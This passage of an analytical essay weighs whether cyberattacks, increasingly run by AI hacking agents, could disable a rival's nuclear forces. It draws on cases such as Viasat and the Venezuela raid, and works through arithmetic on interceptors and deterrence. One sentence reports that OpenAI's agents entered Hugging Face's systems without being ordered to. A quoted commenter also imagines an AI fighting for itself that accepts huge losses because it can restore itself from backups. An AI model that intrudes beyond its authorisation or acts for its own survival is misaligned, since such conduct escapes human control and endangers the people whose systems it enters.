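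The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, comes closest to what a disarming strike would need. The European Union blamed Russia and said the attack began an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. By Viasat's account, it hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems in the weeks that followed. Bahrami and colleagues understate this attack when they describe the cyberattacks of the invasion's opening phase as limited in scale and quickly repaired.

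Even so, Ukraine's armed forces kept communicating. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the military had relied mainly on land lines, with satellite links as a backup. The attack also reached well beyond Ukraine. A German wind-turbine maker lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines, though they continued to generate electricity.

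The North Korean case involves actual missiles, but it is the hardest to interpret. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. The Musudan missile then failed in 88% of its tests. The newspaper mentioned other possible causes, including bad manufacturing, and outsiders cannot tell how many failures sabotage caused. Even if it caused all of them, about one launch in eight still worked.

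Officials have confirmed very little about hacking in **the 2025 strikes on Iran**. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the organisations that supported the bombing of three nuclear sites that June. He also said Iranian air defences appeared not to have seen the American aircraft. He didn't attribute this to hacking, and Israel had already been bombing those defences for more than a week.

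La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela* relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that a US military cyber operation cut the power in Caracas and interfered with air-defence radar during the capture of Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Most residents lost electricity for only a few minutes, but neighbourhoods near the base where American forces seized Maduro went without it for up to 36 hours. The Pentagon had also made sure that the supply could return quickly, which suggests much better control than Sandworm showed.

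Officials have been vaguer on the record. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", and Caine said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to open a path for the helicopters, according to Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela’s defenses and seized Maduro*. More than 150 aircraft took part, and some attacked the air defences with ordinary weapons. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, told Fox News that "we don't really know what cyber did".

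The strongest official claim concerns spying. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*, quotes CIA deputy director Michael Ellis, who credited cyber operations with the "flawless intelligence picture" that let special forces find and seize Maduro within four minutes of landing. Good intelligence on a rival could help an attacker plan a disarming strike, but it would not itself disable any of the rival's systems.

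The raid on Venezuela is still the best public evidence that a state can produce a cyber effect at a chosen moment. But La Tercera's account attributes the success partly to Venezuela's limited cyber defences and dilapidated grid. Bahrami and colleagues find that cyber effects have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker far outmatched its opponent, with other examples including Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and the 2016 American campaign against the Islamic State's online operations. They also doubt that one raid shows the effect is repeatable. A nuclear rival would be a much stronger opponent than Venezuela.

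This record probably leaves out successes, because governments keep their best methods secret and sabotage that looks like an accident never appears in it. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which may well be more common.

### Why speed, intensity and control conflict

Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, attributes these modest results to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. He argues that hackers face this trade-off because they work in secret, through systems that someone else built and runs. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effect is on each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is how well the attacker governs the system and what happens to it.

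An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes. An attacker that reaches into more systems gives more people a chance to notice. Carefully limiting an effect takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three, except in "unicorn" cases where the hackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky.

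Maschmeyer's evidence is five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. The fastest took two or three months and disabled the election commission's computers days before a presidential vote. The commission restored service before polling day from backups the hackers had overlooked. NotPetya took six months and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, but it also spread to 65 countries and hit a Russian state oil company. Maschmeyer thinks its scale was partly an accident.

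Four months after NotPetya, Sandworm released BadRabbit, which used largely the same code. This time the hackers spent 12 months on it and limited how it spread. It reached about 200 targets and had no measurable effect on Ukraine's economy. The two attacks illustrate the trade-off between control and impact, although 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which casts doubt on how well Sandworm controlled it.

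Five cases from one conflict can't establish a general law. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of them tested his prediction that speed alone reduces both intensity and control. The 2016 blackout also has a simpler explanation than a trade-off, since the hackers made an error and the defenders had recent practice. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off and tends to become less effective the more important and urgent its goal.

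A disarming strike would need the highest intensity and near-total control. If Maschmeyer is right, the attacker must give up speed to get them, which a government planning years ahead might accept. His theory doesn't rule out such a strike, but it makes one much less plausible in a sudden crisis. Years of preparation also leave time for someone to find a foothold or for an update to close it.

Maschmeyer allows that rivals with nuclear weapons might accept a poor trade-off. Ordinary war between them is so dangerous that the strategic benefit of sabotage could outweigh its drawbacks, and a side that expects to lose is more likely to accept weak control. These conditions make an attempt more likely but don't improve its chance of success.

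### What AI agents would change

In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer, who was the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber policy, gives a different account of why cyber weapons have stayed tactical. He writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work through complicated classification rules and assemble enough experts. He argues that AI will greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

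Relieving that shortage would make it much easier to hit many targets at the same moment. Sandworm needed 19 months to prepare its attack on three power companies. At that rate, preparing attacks on 300 targets in the same period would take 100 such teams, which is probably more than any state has. AI agents can be copied and run in parallel. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, 300 runs one after another would take more than six months, whereas 300 parallel runs would take only as long as the slowest. According to an article in Just Security, a single deployment of highly autonomous hacking agents could do the work of a whole organisation, with many copies moving through an entire sector at once.

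Automation would help less with the problems that secrecy creates. To strike 300 systems, the people who know the intrusion methods would have to share them with the people planning the rest of the attack, who often work under different rules about what they may see. Agents might help a little by reducing the number of human operators who need to know the methods.

Roughly half of the past failures were predictable. A capable model would probably have caught Sandworm's mistake in 2016, and a more thorough search might have found the election commission's backups in 2014. Rehearsing on a good copy of the target would help with both problems. Maschmeyer expected in 2021 that AI could make large operations easier to control by mapping networks, but also that it would help defenders detect them.

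AI would help an attacker less against what people do outside the network. Both Ukrainian blackouts ended because staff could run the equipment by hand. An attacker can learn that a manual procedure exists but, however skilled, cannot remove it through the network. Replacing old equipment with digital systems could make targets easier to reach, and could also make outages last longer if operators lose the ability to work without computers.

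Just Security also describes small AI models that an attacker might leave on compromised systems to make decisions there. These could adapt when an operator did something unexpected, even without a connection to the attacker, which would address a weakness of earlier malware. But a planner would have less control, because they would have to trust 300 of these models to improvise without supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without anyone ordering them to.

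Bahrami and colleagues are more optimistic than Sulmeyer about the attacker's prospects. They argue that hacking falls short in speed, intensity and control because human operators are limited, not because hacking is inherently limited, so AI can remove these shortfalls. Two of the five work for Dreadnode, a company that builds hacking agents, which gives those two a commercial interest in the claim. Sulmeyer's narrower argument fits the earlier attacks better, because backups and manual controls blunted them regardless of the size of the hacking team.

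They also propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If AI agents can disable systems faster than the defender restores them, reversible damage becomes effectively permanent. That is a plausible way to wear down an economy, but a disarming strike can't tolerate systems coming back even briefly. If agents kept each of 300 systems down 99% of the time, about three would be working at any given moment.

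The attacker would also need to know whether the effects had worked. Bahrami and colleagues call for better battle damage assessment, or measurement of what an attack has done. They quote a 2017 warning by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". A satellite can photograph the crater at a bombed silo, but a command post that has gone silent might be broken, or its crew might have disconnected it on purpose. If the attacker's checks were 99% accurate, they would give the wrong result for about three of the 300 systems, and repeating them would use up minutes in which the defender could launch.

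## Must the hacking be near-perfect if it is only part of the strike?

People who take a disarming strike seriously usually imagine a combined attack rather than hacking alone. Missiles destroy most of the weapons, hacking delays or confuses the response, and interceptors shoot down whatever the rival still launches. Any one of these could then fail fairly often without ruining the attack. This is the best reply to the demand for 99.98% reliability, and the arithmetic partly supports it.

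### What a combined strike asks of hacking

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes a detailed case for such an attack. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, and also wrote the longer Substack essay on AI and counterforce. He argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then afford enough satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, enough accurate missiles to hit them, and enough interceptors to stop the weapons that survive.

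Pimpale's cost forecast looks optimistic on his own evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales about 21%. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would still be roughly a third to a half of the original total. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper components and manufacturing. He does expect components to become cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing.

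Hacking has a small part in Pimpale's plan. He thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but he suggests that flaws found by AI could help to "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence". His longer essay explains why a delay might be enough. The defender has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, choose a response, send the order and launch its missiles in time for them to get clear. If any of these steps takes too long, the attacker's warheads arrive first.

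By his estimate, leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10. If he is right, the silos are vulnerable even without hacking, which only adds to the attacker's margin. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, so hacking would have to delay the response by another 15 minutes or so. Such a delay would gain the attacker very little against a state that never meant to launch on warning. In 1997 an American official said that the policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating.

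Pimpale also thinks that orders to silos would be hard to block, especially if the defender laid plenty of spare cable. Messages to submarines are more vulnerable, so hacking could give the attacker the extra search time that Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours. The attacker would still have to find the submarines before that time ran out.

Hacking might be more useful in the search for targets. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, describes AI combining cyber tools, phone hacks, drones and space sensors to track targets that survive by moving. A modest success rate would be useful here, because an attacker that got into three of a missile unit's ten networks might learn where all its launchers were. Bracken adds that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or find something better.

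### When imperfect layers add up

The earlier missile example, with two shots at each of 300 silos, left about 14 missiles intact on average. Suppose that each carries one warhead, that hacking holds back some of the survivors, and that interceptors then stop some of those launched. If every layer fails independently, the results are:

| What the attacker adds to its missiles | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that none lands |
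|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | practically zero |
| Interceptors that stop 80% | 2.8 | 6% |
| Interceptors that stop 80%, hacking that holds back 50% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Interceptors that stop 95%, hacking that holds back 50% | 0.35 | 70% |
| Interceptors that stop 95%, hacking that holds back 90% | 0.07 | 93% |

In the last row, the hacking fails one time in ten, but the attack as a whole comes close to the 95% standard. An attacker relying on hacking alone would need it to fail no more than about once in 5,800 tries. Critics who compare today's hacking rates directly with 99.98% therefore set too high a standard for an attacker with good missiles and interceptors.

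The layers help this much only because each one catches what the others miss. The calculation changes if the plan depends on the hacking. Suppose the rival will launch all 300 missiles on warning unless the hacking delays it. If the delay fails, about 15 warheads land even with interceptors that stop 95% of them, so a 10% chance of failure is a 10% chance of losing 15 cities. For the whole plan to work 95% of the time, the hacking would have to work at least 95% of the time, though it would have to work only once, not separately against 300 targets. If the plan had three such essential parts, each would need to work about 98.3% of the time.

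The layers also wouldn't fail independently, because a defender that raises its alert level makes the missiles, the hacking and the search all less effective. Pimpale writes in his longer essay that cyberattacks on command systems are the hardest to guarantee of the methods he considers, and that detecting a probe might lead a defender to raise its alert level.

Whether hacking is worth the risk of giving the plan away depends on how good the rest of the attack is. With interceptors that stop 80% of warheads, hacking that holds back half the surviving warheads raises the chance of a clean result from 6% to 25%. That gain would justify including it unless it had more than about a three-in-four chance of giving the plan away, but hardly any leader would attack on a 25% chance. With interceptors that stop 99%, the same hacking raises the chance from 87% to 93%, and a 7% risk of giving the plan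 away would cancel the gain. Moderately effective hacking therefore helps most in attacks that would probably fail anyway, and an attacker whose other weapons were nearly good enough might do better without it.

### Can interceptors deal with the survivors?

If exactly 14 warheads are launched and interceptors stop each one 80% of the time, they stop all 14 only 4% of the time. The table gives 6% because the number of surviving warheads varies around 14. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, the defence would have to stop each warhead about 99.6% of the time.

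Present defences are far from that. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. Against 14 warheads, it could fire three interceptors at each of 12 warheads and four at each of the other two. It would then have about a 29% chance of stopping them all, if each interceptor hit or missed independently of the others and none chased a decoy.

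Raising the number of interceptors to seven per warhead, or 98 for all 14, would give about a 95% chance of stopping every warhead. At the $70 million apiece that the Pentagon quoted in 2011, those 98 would cost about $6.9 billion. At the $3 million apiece that Pimpale thinks AI could make possible, they would cost about $300 million. That excludes the silos, but it is still small compared with the damage a single warhead could do.

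The calculation looks much worse for the attacker if the survivors come from a submarine. Suppose the rival has four boats at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. At least one boat escapes about a third of the time, and by Winter-Levy's figure it could carry as many as 200 warheads. Today's 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of them. For 95% confidence of stopping all 200, the attacker would need to fire 11 interceptors at each, or 2,200 in total, which would cost $6.6 billion even at Pimpale's price. If every warhead travelled with nine decoys that the interceptors couldn't distinguish from it, the attacker would need ten times as many interceptors, at ten times the cost. If the decoys fooled one interceptor, they would probably fool the rest, so firing more might not help.

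Stopping a missile before it releases its warheads and decoys avoids much of this problem. Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, so that some would always be near a launch. He estimates the cost at $20 billion, assuming launch prices fall from about $1,600 to $100 per kilogram and each interceptor costs about $100,000. At today's launch prices, launching them would cost about $160 billion. He also suggests that if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping a salvo of ten from the same place takes 100,000. Since a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles, the proposed fleet might stop only half of one submarine's salvo, leaving the rest to ground-based interceptors.

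Other estimates are less encouraging. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay cross-posted from Substack, says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours of American discussions about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's. That is 175 times Pimpale's figure for the space-based fleet. The two figures don't cover the same equipment or make the same assumptions about AI, but the gap shows how much his case depends on costs falling.

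Pimpale argues mainly from the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence must outspend the attacker. He says the advantage would shift to the defence if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold cut, and he generally forecasts a tenfold one. Even at $100,000 each, stopping a missile with two warheads would cost $1.4 million if the defence fired seven interceptors per warhead.

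Combining interceptors with a first strike shifts this calculation in the attacker's favour. In the missile example, only about one silo in 21 survives, so the defender must build 21 new missiles for one more to survive the attack. The attacker needs only enough interceptors for that one missile, although it also needs 42 more warheads for the new silos. This is the best argument for combining the methods, and it applies much more to fixed silos than to submarines.

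### Cheap ways to spoil the plan

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but without the high level of certainty that would justify trying it. The essay considers combined attacks plausible, because cutting off a rival's leadership might prevent decisions for minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining weapons, and defences would have to stop only the missiles that survived. But it concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China this way.

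The reason is that an unsure attacker waits, and a rival with its own AI industry uses the delay to make its weapons harder to destroy, which makes the attacker even less sure. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will erode. The essay also describes smaller nuclear states as much easier to disarm. Pimpale reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about delay, because he expects the leader in AI to improve its methods faster than the other side can adapt.

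Much of this disagreement depends on whether the defender needs advanced technology to keep up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in the 80,000 Hours interview that it often doesn't. A state can stretch netting over roads, build fake launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. It can also put command bunkers 700 metres underground, where the attacker might be unable to destroy them even if it knew their exact location. If a state had 100 mobile launchers and an AI system could find each one 99% of the time, there would be a 63% chance that it missed at least one. Decoys would force the attacker to use more warheads or accept a lower success rate.

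Pimpale has a reasonable answer to some of this. The longer essay describes how a defender might hide its launchers in tunnels, then have to build sealed or electrified tunnels at great expense because satellites could detect engine exhaust seeping out. He also estimates that designing and building new submarines would take at least five to seven years even with very good AI, while new surveillance satellites might take one or two. A state whose submarines had become visible could therefore be vulnerable for years. But netting and decoys would not take years to deploy, and they only have to make the attacker doubt that its strike would succeed.

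Winter-Levy himself gives the best reason to doubt that defenders will adapt in time. A state might suddenly get much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, without its rivals ever noticing. A hacking breakthrough could go unnoticed in the same way, so the defender might not know it had anything to respond to.

However, the attacker could not hide its missile defence, which the plan relies on to make up for failures elsewhere. Pimpale accepts that a rival would see a large interceptor fleet under construction, and he expects an effective system to take three to five years to build. In that time the defender could add warheads and decoys or disperse its forces, even if it knew nothing about the hacking. The attacker could keep the whole plan secret only by doing without interceptors and accepting that some warheads will land.

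Pre-authorised retaliation is harder to counter. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system are meant for when orders stop coming. Pimpale guesses that transferring launch authority after the loss of a country's leaders would take 5 to 15 minutes, during which fast missiles could destroy more silos. That delay helps the attacker against weapons that have to fire quickly, but a British submarine commander could retaliate days later. Hacking that cut off all contact for too long might even persuade the commander that Britain had been destroyed.

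The certainty an attacker wants also depends on what it fears losing. In the comments under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its writer says that a democratic United States would attack only if it were basically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms. Another commenter suggests that an AI fighting for itself might accept losing 99% of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups. Such an AI would not need near-certainty, but it would be quite unlike any present government.

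### Aims that tolerate failure

Hacking is much better suited to aims that don't require disabling every target. If an attacker had a 30% chance of disabling each of 300 power stations, factories and data centres, it would disable about 90 of them, and nearly always between 70 and 110. That success rate would be a disaster for the attacker in a disarming strike, but it would make for a very serious attack on an economy. The targets wouldn't have to fail at the same moment, and the attacker could return later for the others. The partial success rates that AISI measured on its simulated networks are therefore much more worrying for this kind of attack than for a disarming strike.

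*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state with a large lead might exploit this through "salami-slicing", making a series of demands that are each too small to justify a nuclear war. Meanwhile, it could widen its lead with deniable automated attacks on a rival's industry and military research. The essay compares this with the Cold War, when the expense of the arms race contributed to the Soviet Union's collapse without the United States ever defeating it militarily.

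But doing damage is easier than getting a government to obey. Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed", and adds that even this is generous. He points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it give way on what it cares about most. In such contests the side with more resolve tends to win, even if it is weaker. Secrecy also makes coercion harder, because a victim will give in only if it expects the attacks to stop, and a state that denies being behind them can hardly promise to stop them.

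Another danger is that the target may mistake a limited attack for a larger one. The essay concedes that it is very hard to predict when a demand stops being "sub-nuclear", because a leader may absorb a great deal of pain or react violently to something minor. Hacking increases the danger where civilian and nuclear systems share equipment, because an attack on telephone companies could look like the start of a disarming strike.

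The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons using AI to choose targets could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. Its writer, Daryl Kimball, says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate such an attack, but we can infer little from one case about how another leader would react in a different crisis.

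### What doubt does to the defender

A weak hacking capability could still make nuclear war more likely if the defender believed it was strong. Pimpale ends his article by warning that if major powers come to think AI might undermine their deterrents, they will have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They may also threaten one another's satellites, AI projects and chip factories. This could happen long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

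Larger arsenals are an effective response. If the defender in the table doubled its silos from 300 to 600, and the attacker added enough warheads to fire two at each, the chance that nothing landed would fall from 93% to 87% in the best case and from 25% to 6% in the middle one. But the attacker can expand too, and both sides may end up with more weapons without being any safer. Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their forces to close perceived gaps in deterrence.

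Winter-Levy expects the changes in day-to-day practice to create new dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A state that communicates less with its forces because it fears a rival is listening has less control over them. If it worries that a rival could cut off the leadership, it may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch, which makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

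Fear of hacking is particularly hard to settle because a government can't count the flaws a rival has found in its command system the way it can count the rival's silos from orbit. Results like those from Zero Energy may add to its worry. The government can search its own system for flaws, as Lalwani recommends, but finding some doesn't prove that none are left.

The doubt can delay a launch as well as hasten it. A leader who suspects hackers faked a warning has a reason to wait for confirmation, perhaps until a warhead explodes, while one who thinks they are about to cut communications has a reason to send orders early or delegate the authority to launch. Which reason is stronger probably depends on the state's weapons. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait, but one that relies on silos might lose most of its force by waiting.

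Governments have misread ordinary faults before. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and leaders briefly took it for Soviet jamming. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone in the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to call the president, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. If leaders expect hacking to precede an attack, they will more readily see any failure of a radar or communications link as the start of an attack.

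Launching faster can therefore leave a state less secure. Suppose a government believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its rival will attempt a disarming strike, and that launching on warning would deter the attempt completely. If launching on warning raises the yearly chance of an accidental launch by more than 1 in 1,000, the policy makes nuclear war more likely, even if the government was right about its rival. If the rival's hackers were much less capable than the government feared, the policy would raise the risk of war even at far lower accident rates.

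China may already be making this trade. Pimpale reports claims that fear of an American first strike was among the reasons China moved towards launch on warning. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025. That fear is at least as much about missiles and attacks on the leadership as about hacking, and China may have other reasons to build more weapons.

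Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give them more time to discover that an alarm was false. Lalwani adds that officials should be careful about calling AI a race to a "wonder weapon", since such talk can worsen nuclear competition by itself. Even a government with no way into a worried rival's command system would struggle to reassure that rival, because it couldn't prove it had no access. A government that did have access would lose it by revealing it.
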